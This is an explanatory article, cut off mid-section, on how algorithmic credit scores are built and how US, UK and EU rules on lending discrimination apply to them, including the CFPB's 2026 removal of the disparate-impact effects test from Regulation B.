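# Fairness rules for algorithmic credit scoring in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union

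## How a credit score is made and how it can treat groups unequally

Algorithmic credit scoring uses statistical models to help decide who can borrow money and on what terms. A credit score is a number that a model computes from data about a person to estimate how likely they are to repay. Lenders use it as one part of a creditworthiness assessment, their judgement of whether an applicant can and will repay. Other businesses use scores too. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau (a company that collects records of people's debts and payments), supplies the same score to banks, telecoms firms and mail-order retailers.

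Credit scoring goes back to 1941, when David Durand applied statistical classification to instalment loans. By the 1990s logistic regression had become the industry's default method, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026). Scoring replaced much of loan officers' personal judgement, and the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) concluded that it probably made decisions more consistent and left less room for race or sex to influence them. The report also found that Black and Hispanic people had lower scores on average than white and Asian people. A model can apply the same calculation to everyone and still lead a lender to refuse far more people from one group than from another. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all forbid discrimination in lending, but they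 differ on when such a result is illegal.

### From past loans to a score

A developer starts with old loans whose outcomes are known and labels each one good or bad according to a definition of default. A loan is commonly labelled bad if the borrower fell 90 days behind within a set period. The developer then matches the labels with input variables such as income, existing debts and earlier late payments.

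Poretschkin and Naeven (2026) work through the remaining steps in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, using a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. They dropped age and number of dependents on ethical grounds and held back 30% of the records to test the result. A bank's developers often start with hundreds of variables and discard most because the data are patchy, a rule forbids their use, or the variables predict little.

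The developer next cuts each surviving variable into bands and calculates a "weight of evidence" for each band, which is the natural logarithm of the band's share of all good loans divided by its share of all bad loans. In Poretschkin and Naeven's training data, people earning up to 2,692 a month had 13.1% of the good loans and 17.6% of the bad ones, so their band has a weight of ln(0.131/0.176), or about −0.30. The top band, from 9,900 a month, has a weight of +0.45.

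Logistic regression combines these weights into a probability of default (PD):

PD = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Each x is the applicant's weight of evidence on one variable. Each β is a coefficient that the fitting procedure sets so that the predicted probabilities match the recorded defaults as closely as possible. Because the terms add up, the developer can rescale them into points and print them as a table called a scorecard. Poretschkin and Naeven scaled theirs so that 20 extra points double the odds of repayment. An applicant with a 5% probability of default has repayment odds of 19 to 1. One who scores 20 points higher has odds of 38 to 1, or about a 2.6% probability of default. Two variables from the scorecard they built by hand show how the points work.

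| Variable | Band | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Times 30–59 days late in the past two years | None | 8 |
| | One | −14 |
| | Two or more | −29 |
| Share of available credit in use | Up to 10% | 26 |
| | 10–30% | 16 |
| | 30–60% | 0 |
| | 60–90% | −15 |
| | 90% or more | −27 |

An applicant with two late payments scores 37 points lower than an otherwise identical applicant with none. On this scale, a 37-point drop divides the estimated odds of repayment by about 3.6.

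The lender may then use the score to refuse applications below a cut-off, or to set the price of the loan according to risk. Osterrieder's lecture notes on credit scoring give the standard formula for expected loss, which is the probability of default times the share of the debt that the lender would fail to recover times the amount owed. For a $10,000 loan with a 40% loss on default, the expected loss is $200 at a 5% probability of default and $400 at 10%. The lender must earn this back through a higher rate or avoid it by refusing the loan. The model estimates only the probability of default, and the lender chooses the cut-off as a commercial decision. Where many members of one group score just below the cut-off, shifting it by a few points changes how many of them get a loan.

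### Scorecards and machine-learning models

The main alternative to the scorecard is the gradient-boosted tree model. A decision tree sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions. Boosting fits one small tree, fits another to the errors left by the first, and repeats this until hundreds of trees together produce the estimate. On a scorecard, using 90% of one's credit limit lowers every applicant's score by the same number of points. In a boosted model, the effect can vary with the applicant's payment history and the age of the credit file, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes. That flexibility can improve prediction, but, as *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring* points out, it also means there is no table of coefficients to give a regulator.

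The number of variables in a credit score is a poor guide to how complicated it is. SCHUFA's previous method drew on about 250 data points and its new one uses twelve criteria, according to the law firm PwC Legal. Anyone can now add up the points by hand. For example, a record without payment disruptions earns 264 of the maximum 999 points. A boosted model with twelve variables could still be hard to follow, because the effect of each variable may depend on the other eleven.

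The two methods can also be combined. Poretschkin and Naeven built a second scorecard in which a decision tree chose the bands and an automatic search chose the variables, and then fitted an ordinary logistic regression. On AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen bad one, the automated version scored 0.852 and the manual one 0.850. This small difference is weak evidence about what machine learning can add at a bank, because the automatic search had only eight variables to choose from. In *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), a set of meetings between the European Central Bank (ECB) and 13 banks, most participants reported that AI had improved the performance of their scoring models, though the ECB did not verify this.

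### Who builds scores

Credit bureaus build scores from the records they hold. In the United States, the three national bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, jointly own VantageScore, whose 4.0 version estimates the chance that a person will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years (Horwich 2026, *Why do some people pay loans on time?*). British bureaus also draw on public sources such as the electoral register and bankruptcy filings.

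Many banks also build their own models. According to a scorecard textbook from the software company SAS, Basel II, an international accord on bank capital, encouraged this because banks that chose its internal-ratings approaches had to estimate default themselves. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the banks in the ECB workshops had developed their AI scoring models in-house and ran them beside older tools. They mainly used models built from decision trees. None used generative AI for scoring, and none let a model continue learning after deployment. Staff made the final decision on most loans, and automation was largely confined to small retail loans.

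Lenders can also license a model from another company, as Upstart's partner lenders do in the United States, according to the rating agency KBRA. According to Upstart's *Letter to Shareholders*, the training data for its machine-learning credit model held more than 100 million repayment events by the end of 2025. A small lender could gather far fewer alone. A lender that uses such a model to refuse an applicant may therefore know little about how the score was produced, which complicates any rule that holds the lender responsible for it.

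### What counts as discrimination

A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. Sex is one in all three jurisdictions, so a bank may not refuse a woman credit because of her sex. The lists differ slightly. For example, US credit law covers people who live on public assistance, but the British list does not.

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. A bank that demands a guarantor from women, but not from men with the same income and record, discriminates directly. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. A lender that refuses all part-time workers will turn down more women than men wherever more women work part-time, and whether the rule is legal then depends on how good the lender's reason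 is.

| Idea | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trait | Prohibited basis | Protected characteristic | Protected ground |
| Worse treatment because of the trait | Disparate treatment | Direct discrimination | Direct discrimination |
| Neutral rule with an unjustified unequal effect | Disparate impact, or the effects test | Indirect discrimination | Indirect discrimination |

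The terms are more alike than the laws. In April 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that removed the effects test from its credit discrimination regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, and stated that the underlying statute does not recognise liability for disparate impact.

Lawyers in all three places use "proxy" to mean a variable that stands in for a protected characteristic because the two are correlated. The usual example is the postcode. Where ethnic groups live in different neighbourhoods, a model that marks down certain postcodes also marks down certain groups. A lender discriminates directly if it uses postcodes in order to keep a group out, and may discriminate indirectly, depending on its justification, if it uses them because they predict default. The UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020) says this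 distinction may blur as algorithms get better at deducing protected characteristics from other data, so that some uses of proxies could arguably amount to direct discrimination.

A variable in a credit score can be partly a proxy for a trait such as race or age and still predict default in its own right. The Federal Reserve tested for proxies in 2007 by refitting its own scoring model on people of a single race, and then on people of a single age group. A variable that matters only because it stands in for race should lose its weight when everyone in the sample has the same race. Scores barely changed in the race test but did change in the age test, and the staff traced that change to the length of a person's credit history, which partly stood in for age. Credit history length also predicted default among people of the same age, so dropping it would have made the model less accurate. The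 study used records from 2003 and 2004 and variables from credit files alone, so it cannot show that modern models using wider data are free of proxies.

### Why deleting race or sex does not close the gap

US credit scores may not use race, income, location or age. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. It found that the average VantageScore 4.0 in 2020 was 719 for white people, 670 for Hispanic people and 621 for Black people. The median score for Black people was below the minimum for a conventional mortgage.

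The gap remains because the other variables differ between the groups. By age 30, 73% of Black people had a debt at least 90 days overdue on their credit report, against 36% of white people, and the most common source was an unpaid phone or utility bill. Suppose that 10% of one group and 30% of another have two recent late payments, and that everyone else has none. The scorecard above takes 37 points from each person with the late payments, so this variable alone puts the group averages 7.4 points apart, even though the scorecard doesn't use race or sex. In a model with many variables, a combination of them can also reveal a trait such as race or sex, even if each one alone is only loosely related to it.

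A gap in scores between groups does not show whether the scores are wrong. Bakker and colleagues found that among people with a score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of white people fell seriously behind on payments in the next four years, so the score understated the average risk of Black borrowers. But Horwich reports, from an earlier version of the study, that Black 25-year-olds with spotless records both before and after being scored had scores more than 30 points lower than white people with equally clean records. Careful payers in a group with more defaults get lower scores because their files resemble those of people who default.

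Deleting the data also makes the gap harder to see. One major bank told the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation that it held its customers' sex, age and postcode, which let it test its models for bias by sex and age but not by race.

### Two kinds of duty

The rules on scoring impose two kinds of duty. Under an outcome duty, such as those in discrimination law, a court or regulator looks at how a lender treated people or how its rules affected them. Under a process duty, the regulator looks at whether a company built, tested and documented its system properly before anyone used it. The EU's AI Act, which lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, consists largely of process duties, which apply on top of European discrimination law.

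Where the law recognises indirect discrimination, a bank can complete all the required paperwork and still break an outcome duty if its model disadvantages women without good reason. It can also break a process duty by skipping required tests, even if no applicant is harmed. Outcome duties address harm directly, but someone has to notice the harm first, and a refused applicant rarely knows how the lender treated everyone else. Process duties apply earlier, but they reward good record-keeping as well as good models.

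Discrimination law applies whether a lender relies on a loan officer's hunch, a paper scorecard or a boosted model, whereas the AI Act's duties apply only to an "AI system". Singh and colleagues noted in November 2025 that it was still unclear whether logistic regression qualifies. Poretschkin and Naeven argue that the answer depends on the whole workflow. Their automated scorecard, in which the data determined the bands, has the "capability to infer" that the Act's definition requires. Their manual scorecard may fall outside the definition, although it ranks borrowers almost as well as the automated one.

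## How the White House, the UK data ethics centre and the European Commission framed the duty not to discriminate

Between 2016 and 2021, the White House, the UK government's advisers on data ethics and the European Commission each published an account of how algorithms can discriminate, including in credit, and what to do about it. These documents placed no legal duty on lenders when published, but they gave regulators and lawmakers guidance on what to look for, and their approaches were quite different. The White House has since reversed its position, while the Commission's ideas became the basis of the AI Act.

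### The White House from Obama to Biden

In May 2016 President Barack Obama's staff published *Big Data: A Report on Algorithmic Systems, Opportunity, and Civil Rights*. Its credit case study began with people who could not get affordable loans because they had little or no credit history, according to the contents page reprinted by Data Science Central. Lenders could score these people using other records, such as phone bills, education and social media connections, but Nextgov reported in *White House* (2016) that Obama's staff also saw a risk of reinforcing existing disparities in credit. A phone bill shows whether someone pays on time, but education and social connections also reflect family income and neighbourhood, so a model that relies on them can carry old inequalities into new loans.

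White House staff saw a risk of discrimination both in the data that go into a model and in the model's design, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *White House Releases Report on Big Data and Discrimination*. They asked companies to build in fair treatment from the start, which they called "equal opportunity by design". They wrote that the report's purpose was "not to offer remedies", a passage quoted in the security writer Bruce Schneier's *White House Report on Big Data Discrimination*. Lenders could ignore the report without breaking any rule, though the existing credit statutes still applied.

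In November 2020, President Donald Trump's budget director, Russell Vought, sent the heads of all federal agencies, including the independent ones, the Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), also known as M-21-06. The guidance listed ten principles for agencies to weigh when they considered regulating private uses of AI. The seventh, on fairness, was to consider discrimination in a system's outcomes and whether the system might reduce "unlawful, unfair, or otherwise unintended discrimination as compared to existing processes".

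That comparison is central to the memo. Vought added that if an AI application lessens a risk that would otherwise exist, regulations should presumably permit it, and warned agencies against holding AI to "an impossibly high standard". How easily a model passes this test therefore depends largely on the lender's existing process. The test is fairly easy for a model that replaces a loan officer's judgement, if the Federal Reserve was right in 2007 that scoring left less room for race and sex to influence decisions. It is harder for a boosted model that replaces a scorecard, because the scorecard has already removed the loan officer's discretion.

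The memo bound agencies only loosely and did not bind lenders. Agencies could take no action, run pilot programmes with safe harbours, or rely on private certification schemes. Vought called targeted conformity assessment by agencies "essential" to flexible regulation, but told them to consider private-sector assessment before proposing rules or compliance programmes. Brookings objected in *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* that the memo turned sensible principles into a checklist that agencies had to clear before they could regulate. Agencies had until 17 May 2021 to submit plans for following the memo, by which time Joe Biden was president.

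The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which Biden's Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022, defined algorithmic discrimination to include unjustified differences in impact as well as in treatment, and listed credit scoring among the uses it covered. It called on developers to use representative data, guard against proxies, test for disparities before and after launch, reduce any they found, and publish the results where possible. One of its examples was a lending model that used education and employment history and charged people who had attended historically Black colleges more to refinance student loans, even after controlling for other credit factors.

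The Blueprint stated that it was non-binding and did not represent government policy. Biden went further in an October 2023 executive order on AI, which encouraged the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Federal Housing Finance Agency to consider making the companies they regulate check underwriting models for bias. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

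### Executive Order 14281 and the orders that followed

On 23 April 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". He told every agency to give low priority to enforcing statutes and regulations to the extent that they include such liability. The Attorney General, the CFPB and the other agencies that enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act had 45 days to review their pending cases that relied on disparate impact and act in line with the new policy. Agencies had 90 days to review existing consent judgments and injunctions based on disparate impact.

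Trump argued that the law guarantees equal opportunity, not equal outcomes. He reasoned that a business that faces liability for a statistical gap will watch its racial numbers and adjust them, so the disparate impact doctrine pushes businesses into treating people by race. The concern has some force in credit, because a lender has to look at race or sex to close a gap. But Trump overstated the doctrine when he described it as a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ, since a business can still justify the rule that caused the gap.

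The order was also a departure from policy in Trump's first term. In 2020 Vought had told agencies to consider unintended discrimination, and he was budget director again when Trump signed the 2025 order.

An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal an act of Congress. Trump's order gave lenders no new defence in court and left private lawsuits and state law in place, although it directed the Attorney General to look for ways to override state rules on disparate impact. Its immediate effect was that a lender whose model produced a large gap between groups without intent to discriminate had less reason to expect a federal case. The CFPB then removed the effects test from its credit regulation in April 2026.

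Trump's later orders continued to target intentional discrimination while easing other controls. In August 2025 he ordered regulators to search their supervisory and complaint data for banks that had denied people services because of their religion. According to the law firm Sidley, regulators are to refer such a bank to the Attorney General if it does not comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In December 2025 he issued an order against state AI laws, in which he singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that it could lead models to produce false results.

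The order on mortgage credit of 13 March 2026, which Ballotpedia reprints in *Executive Order* (2026), would affect how regulators find discrimination, though it does not mention it. Trump asked the CFPB to consider exempting more small banks from reporting under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, which makes lenders record the race and sex of mortgage applicants. He also asked regulators to consider discouraging fines under consumer finance laws unless a violation was wilful, knowing or reckless. Neither request changes a rule by itself, but if regulators follow them, they will have less data on small lenders and weaker penalties for careless mistakes.

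### The UK review: banks that could not test themselves

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was an expert committee that the UK government set up in 2018 to advise it, with no power to make rules. In the October 2018 Budget, the Chancellor asked it to investigate bias in algorithms. It published its *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* in November 2020. For the chapter on financial services, its staff interviewed mainly traditional banks and credit bureaus.

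The UK data ethics centre found that lenders were keen to check their models for bias but often lacked the means. Banks usually left out protected characteristics and any variables they thought were strongly correlated with them. Neither the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the sector's lead regulator, nor any standards body had set a threshold for bias, so each lender used its own judgement. One London fintech company told the centre that it relied on "fairness through unawareness", which meant keeping protected characteristics out of its loan model. It also monitored performance and had staff reject or transform any variable that did not fit the expected pattern. This approach may catch odd variables, but it cannot show how many women or Black applicants the company refuses.

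The centre used the Apple Card to illustrate the problem. The web entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained in 2019 that Goldman Sachs had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Goldman replied that it did not consider gender and therefore could not discriminate by it. A few months earlier, in *Public attitudes on the fair use of data and algorithms in finance* (2020), the centre had cited the case as an example of the difficulty banks face when they avoid collecting sensitive data and then cannot test for indirect discrimination. New York's regulator later found no unlawful discrimination.

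None of the review's 17 recommendations was specific to finance, but three bear directly on lenders.

- Recommendation 6 asked the government and regulators to give clear guidance on collecting and using protected-characteristic data. The centre found that many organisations wrongly believed that data protection law forbade this.
- Recommendation 10 asked for guidance on what the Equality Act 2010 requires of organisations that use algorithms, including which methods of reducing bias are lawful. Some corrections risk becoming unlawful positive discrimination, where an organisation favours one group because of the characteristic.
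- Recommendation 11 asked the government to check whether that guidance was enough, and to consider new regulations or an amendment to the Act if it was not.

The centre saw no need at that stage for a new regulator or act of Parliament. It thought existing law would be enough with guidance on how it applied.

Only part of the explanation appeared. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the Equality Act, published guidance on AI in 2022, but wrote it for public bodies. In 2021 the government had launched a standard for publishing information about algorithms, following another of the recommendations, but it too covered only the public sector. The centre returned to the data problem in June 2023 with a report on access to demographic data, in which it explored using trusted intermediaries and inferring missing characteristics from proxies. By then it was part of a government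 department, which renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in February 2024. Banks therefore got no rule from the review, and the government has not made the amendment to the Equality Act that recommendation 11 proposed as a fallback.

### What people thought of proxies in lending

The centre also wanted to know whether the public would accept lenders using data that could stand in for sex or ethnicity. It commissioned an experiment from the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company that began as a government unit. *Fairness perceptions of algorithms and proxy information* (2020) reports the results.

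Some participants played bankers and chose between two lending strategies. Bank A used ordinary financial information such as salary, employment and debts, and paid the banker £5. Bank B used "advanced computing techniques" and more personal information, and paid £6.50. In August and September 2019, another 1,828 people, the spectators, each saw a pair of bankers who had chosen differently, and could move money from one to the other. The researchers promised to pay out one pair in five, so a spectator's decision could change what the bankers earned. Moving 75p from Bank B's banker would leave both with £5.75, and moving more would punish that banker for choosing Bank B.

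The researchers randomly assigned spectators to one of four descriptions of Bank B. The neutral one mentioned only the techniques and the extra data. The other three added that the bank might offer different levels of credit to different groups because of information linked to sex or ethnicity or taken from social media.

| Description of Bank B | Average moved to Bank A's banker | Spectators who moved more than 75p |
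|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28p | 17.5% |
| Data linked to sex | 62p | 31.8% |
| Data linked to ethnicity | 63p | 33.5% |
| Social media data | 76p | 33.8% |

The three warnings raised the average by 35p to 45p after adjustment for the spectators' characteristics, with no statistically significant differences between the warnings. Spectators in the neutral group moved 155p away from a bank that avoided UK corporation tax, 127p more than they moved from the neutral Bank B. By that measure, people minded the proxies about a third as much as tax avoidance. But the tax question was hypothetical, which may have made people harsher.

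The experiment shows that people dislike a bank whose data may lead to unequal credit. It is weaker evidence of how people view proxies themselves, because each warning mentioned the unequal result as well as the data. In the sex condition, the examples of linked data were salary and occupation, and Bank A also used salary. Spectators may have been reacting to being told about a gap in credit that Bank A could also have produced.

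The researchers asked spectators to assume that Bank B predicted repayment better, and to say whether they would change their decision. In the sex and ethnicity groups, spectators who had already thought Bank B more accurate cut the transfer by about 40p, while the others barely changed it. A lender that defends a gap by pointing to better predictions may therefore persuade few of the people who doubt its model.

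In its review, the centre reported some of these results more firmly than the data allow. It wrote that the people most at risk of discrimination felt most strongly that proxies were unfair, but the difference between women and men was not significant (p = 0.165), and the sample was far too small to compare ethnic groups reliably. It also wrote that people were less concerned about social media data than about data linked to sex and ethnicity, although the social media condition drew the largest penalty in the experiment.

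### The European Commission: checks before the product reaches the market

The European Commission treated discrimination partly as a problem of product safety. In February 2020 it published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a consultation document with no legal force. The Commission accepted that people are biased too, but argued that the same bias in an AI system could affect many more people without the social controls that restrain human behaviour. It saw this wider reach as a reason for extra rules, whereas Vought, in his memo, asked whether a machine was better than the person it replaced.

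The Commission's White Paper proposed mandatory requirements only for high-risk applications, covering training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and robustness, and human oversight, with further rules for remote biometric identification. On training data, the Commission suggested that developers should have to take reasonable measures against prohibited discrimination, for example by using datasets that adequately represent sex, ethnicity and other protected grounds. On human oversight, it wrote that a system might refuse a credit card application on its own, provided that a person could review the refusal afterwards.

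A high-risk system would have to go through a conformity assessment before sale, similar to those the EU already used for many products. The assessment could include testing, inspection or certification, and checks of the algorithm and the data used to develop it. A developer whose training data did not meet the requirements might have to retrain the system in the EU.

The European Commission's White Paper left unclear whether a bank's scoring model would count as high-risk. It generally required both a risky sector and a risky use, and its examples of risky sectors were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector. It treated some uses, such as recruitment, as high-risk in any sector, and left open whether to add others that affected consumer rights.

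In its proposal for an AI Act on 21 April 2021, the Commission replaced the two-part test with a list of uses that included AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. In the recitals, the part of an EU law that explains its reasons, the Commission wrote that these systems determine access to money and to essential services such as housing, electricity and telecoms. It added that they may discriminate by perpetuating historical patterns based on ethnic origin, disability, age or sexual orientation, or by creating new ones. The Commission exempted small providers that built a system for their own use, reasoning that the effects would be very limited and applicants could go elsewhere. Legislators later removed that exemption.

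The proposal turned the White Paper's general idea about data into a duty. Training, validation and test data had to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, and developers had to examine them for possible biases. Providers could process sensitive data such as ethnicity, with safeguards, where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This addressed part of the problem the British banks had described. Breaches of the data rules could bring fines of up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, the same maximum as for banned uses of AI.

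The assessment was milder than the White Paper had suggested, because most providers of credit-scoring systems would check their own compliance without an outside certifier. For lenders that were banks, the Commission made the procedure part of supervisors' existing reviews of banks' risks and controls. The proposal set no limit on how far approval rates could differ between groups and gave refused applicants no right to complain under it. The Commission expected it to complement existing discrimination law, which would still determine whether a refusal was legal. Like the White Paper, the proposal was not binding. The EU's legislators adopted a final version in 2024.

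### The same model under each approach

The documents would send a lender looking for different evidence.

| Document | Who had to follow it | What a lender would need to answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House report, 2016 | Nobody | Do the data or the design carry old inequalities into the model? | A review of data sources and design choices |
| M-21-06, 2020 | Federal agencies | Does the model discriminate less than the process it replaces? | Results by group under both processes |
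| Blueprint, 2022 | Nobody | Are there unjustified gaps, and has the lender reduced them? | Tests for disparities before and after launch |
| Executive Order 14281, 2025 | Federal agencies | Did the lender treat anyone worse because of a protected characteristic? | Model inputs, internal records and the treatment of similar applicants |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2020 | Nobody | Can the lender measure and explain its results by group? | Data on protected characteristics and an explainable model |
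| Commission's proposal, 2021 | Nobody until adoption | Did the provider build and check the system properly before use? | Technical documents, data records and an examination for bias |

Suppose a bank's scorecard approves 60% of men and 42% of women, an approval ratio (the women's rate divided by the men's) of 0.70. The bank wants to switch to a boosted model that approves 64% of men and 48% of women, for a ratio of 0.75. Its developers have also built a version that predicts default almost as well and approves 63% of men and 52% of women, for a ratio of 0.83.

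Under Vought's memo, an agency would have little reason to object to the boosted model, because both groups do better than before and the gap narrows. The agency would not consider the third version. Under the Blueprint, the third version is the main issue, because it shows that the bank could reduce the gap while giving up little. Under Executive Order 14281, a federal agency would not pursue the bank over any of the three ratios alone. The bank might even hesitate to choose the third version if its only reason was that more women would pass, since someone could call that a decision based on sex.

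The British centre would first ask whether the bank had recorded its applicants' sex and could calculate the ratios. The bank probably could, but many British banks could not do the same for ethnicity, so they would miss a gap of the same size. Once a bank had found a gap, it would have to explain it and, if challenged, justify it under the Equality Act.

The Commission's proposal would require the developers to show that the training data adequately represented women, that they had checked for bias, and that staff could oversee the system. A ratio of 0.75 would not on its own determine whether the system complied.

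## Which discrimination rules bind a lender in the United States

Two federal statutes forbid discrimination in lending, and state laws add to both. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers all credit, and the Fair Housing Act covers loans tied to a home. For a lender with a scoring model, the main difference between them is now whether an unintended gap between groups can break the law. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that it can under the Fair Housing Act. Since 2026 the CFPB has taken the opposite view of ECOA, and two sets of plaintiffs are suing to overturn its rule.

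### Whom the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Two years later it added race, colour, religion, national origin and age (for applicants old enough to sign a contract). Lenders also may not treat people worse because their income comes from public assistance, or because they used their rights under federal consumer credit law in good faith, for example by contesting a debt collector's demand. The Act does not list disability as a protected characteristic.

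The ban covers "any aspect of a credit transaction", including the interest rate and the credit limit as well as the decision to lend. It protects businesses that borrow as well as consumers, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the new rule.

Age is a partial exception. Under the official commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a statistically sound scoring system may use age as a predictor if it does not count an older applicant's age against them. VantageScore leaves age out, but a lender's own scorecard may include it. A lender that uses age this way must keep checking that the system predicts default among its own customers, even if the system was built from data pooled by several lenders.

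### The effects test from 1977 to 2026

Congress left the detailed rules to the Federal Reserve Board, which issued them as Regulation B. In 1977 the Board added a footnote stating that Congress had intended an "effects test" to apply to judgements of creditworthiness. The test came from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which Black workers challenged a power company that required a high-school diploma and passing scores on general aptitude tests for its better jobs. The Supreme Court ruled for the workers because these requirements excluded far more Black people than white people and the company had not shown that they related to the work. The Court did not require proof of intent to discriminate.

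In 1985 the Board published a commentary on the test, which came down to three questions:

1. Does the lender's practice have a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group?
2. If so, does the practice meet a legitimate business need?
3. Could the lender reasonably meet that need as well by means that have a less unequal effect?

In employment cases, which Congress used as the model, the worker has to prove the first and third points and the employer the second. The Board's example was a minimum income requirement for an overdraft, which could exclude women and minority applicants more often. The lender could probably keep the requirement if income had a demonstrable link to creditworthiness for that amount of credit.

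The bank in the earlier example uses a boosted model that approves 64% of men and 48% of women, a ratio of 0.75. Under the effects test, a woman whom the bank refused could cite that ratio. The bank would answer that the model meets a legitimate need by predicting default. She could then cite the version that predicts almost as well and has a ratio of 0.83. The outcome would depend on whether "almost as well" is good enough, since the commentary asked whether the alternative could reasonably meet the need "as well". Regulation B set no figure for how much accuracy a lender had to give up, or for how large a gap in approval rates a claim required.

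In 1994, the Justice Department and seven other federal bodies jointly accepted that ECOA covers disparate impact, as NCLC points out. The CFPB kept the disparate impact test when it took over Regulation B in 2011, and no administration reversed the 1994 position until the current one did.

### What the CFPB changed

The CFPB proposed its rule in November 2025, citing Trump's Executive Order 14281 against disparate-impact liability. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the text as proposed on 22 April 2026. Russell Vought, who had written the White House's 2020 guidance on AI, signed it as acting director. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

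| Part of Regulation B | Before 21 July 2026 | Since 21 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1002.6(a), on how a lender may use information | Congress intended an "effects test" to apply to creditworthiness | "The Act does not provide that the 'effects test' applies" |
| Comment 6(a)-2, which explains that section | A neutral practice with a disproportionate effect may be illegal unless it meets a business need that a less unequal practice could not meet as well | A neutral practice is legal unless it works as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" by protected characteristic |
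| Comment 2(p)-4, on credit scoring systems | Applicants could challenge neutral factors in a score under the effects test | No reference to the effects test |

The third change affects algorithmic lending most directly. The remaining part of that comment concerns disparate treatment. It describes scoring systems as generally objective and warns of problems mainly where staff use discretion alongside the score. A lender whose loan officers can override the model therefore still has to check whether they do so more often for some groups than for others.

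The CFPB made two further changes that affect what lenders can do about a gap. The first concerns special purpose credit programmes, which ECOA permits for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. A for-profit lender may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. It may still use another protected characteristic, such as age, but only if it has evidence that each participant would have been refused credit because of it. A bank that finds its model refuses many creditworthy Black applicants can therefore no longer offer a programme open only to Black borrowers.

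The second concerns discouragement. Regulation B used to cover acts and practices that might discourage people from applying, which according to NCLC included targeted advertising. It now covers only words and images that a lender knows or should know would lead a reasonable person to expect worse treatment because of a protected characteristic. The CFPB added that encouraging one group to apply does not discourage another. An online lender that shows its best card only to men may therefore be harder to challenge under the discouragement rule, although someone could still sue it for intentional discrimination under other laws.

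The CFPB did not change other parts of Regulation B, including lenders' duties to keep records and to send an adverse action notice when they refuse credit.

### When a model learns a proxy that nobody intended

Suppose a card issuer trains a boosted model on applicants' bank transactions, with no field for sex. Applicants with a certain mix of pharmacy, childcare and clothing purchases default slightly more often in the training data, so the model lowers their scores. Most of these applicants are women. No developer chose the pattern, and nobody noticed it.

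A woman whom the issuer refused could have challenged the model for its effect under the old commentary, but she has no claim under the new one, because no one designed or applied the pattern intending to disadvantage women. The model is a statistical proxy for sex, but the rule prohibits a proxy only if someone meant it to work as one.

The law is less clear once the issuer's staff test the model, discover that the pattern disadvantages women and keep it because it improves prediction. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a Massachusetts hiring preference for veterans, nearly all of whom were men, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. If courts apply the same distinction under ECOA, the issuer could keep the pattern. It would break the law if a manager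 kept the pattern to have fewer female customers.

Proving that motive would be difficult because the applicant would need internal records, and a model's training log is unlikely to contain a reason for any single pattern. An industry group told the CFPB that evidence of unequal effects could still help prove intent, for example when a lender applies a neutral policy inconsistently. Others asked the CFPB to declare that statistics alone can never prove intent, but it declined, saying that courts are better placed to judge what evidence is enough.

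The CFPB also declined to confirm in the regulation that lenders may keep estimating the demographic make-up of their applicant pool to check their own compliance, calling the subject too detailed for a rule. A lender that tests its model for gaps between groups therefore gets no assurance from the CFPB, and if it finds a gap and does nothing, it has created a record that a plaintiff might use. The rule weakens lenders' incentive under ECOA to test their models.

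Consumer groups argued that an effects test matters most for AI models, since intent is so hard to establish. The CFPB replied that intentional proxies remain illegal, that liability for effects could burden AI developers and hold back models that might widen access to credit, and that in any case Congress had made the choice. Only the last argument would answer the complaint of the woman in the example, because nobody intended the proxy she objects to. The lawsuits are about whether Congress did make that choice.

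### The argument over "on the basis of"

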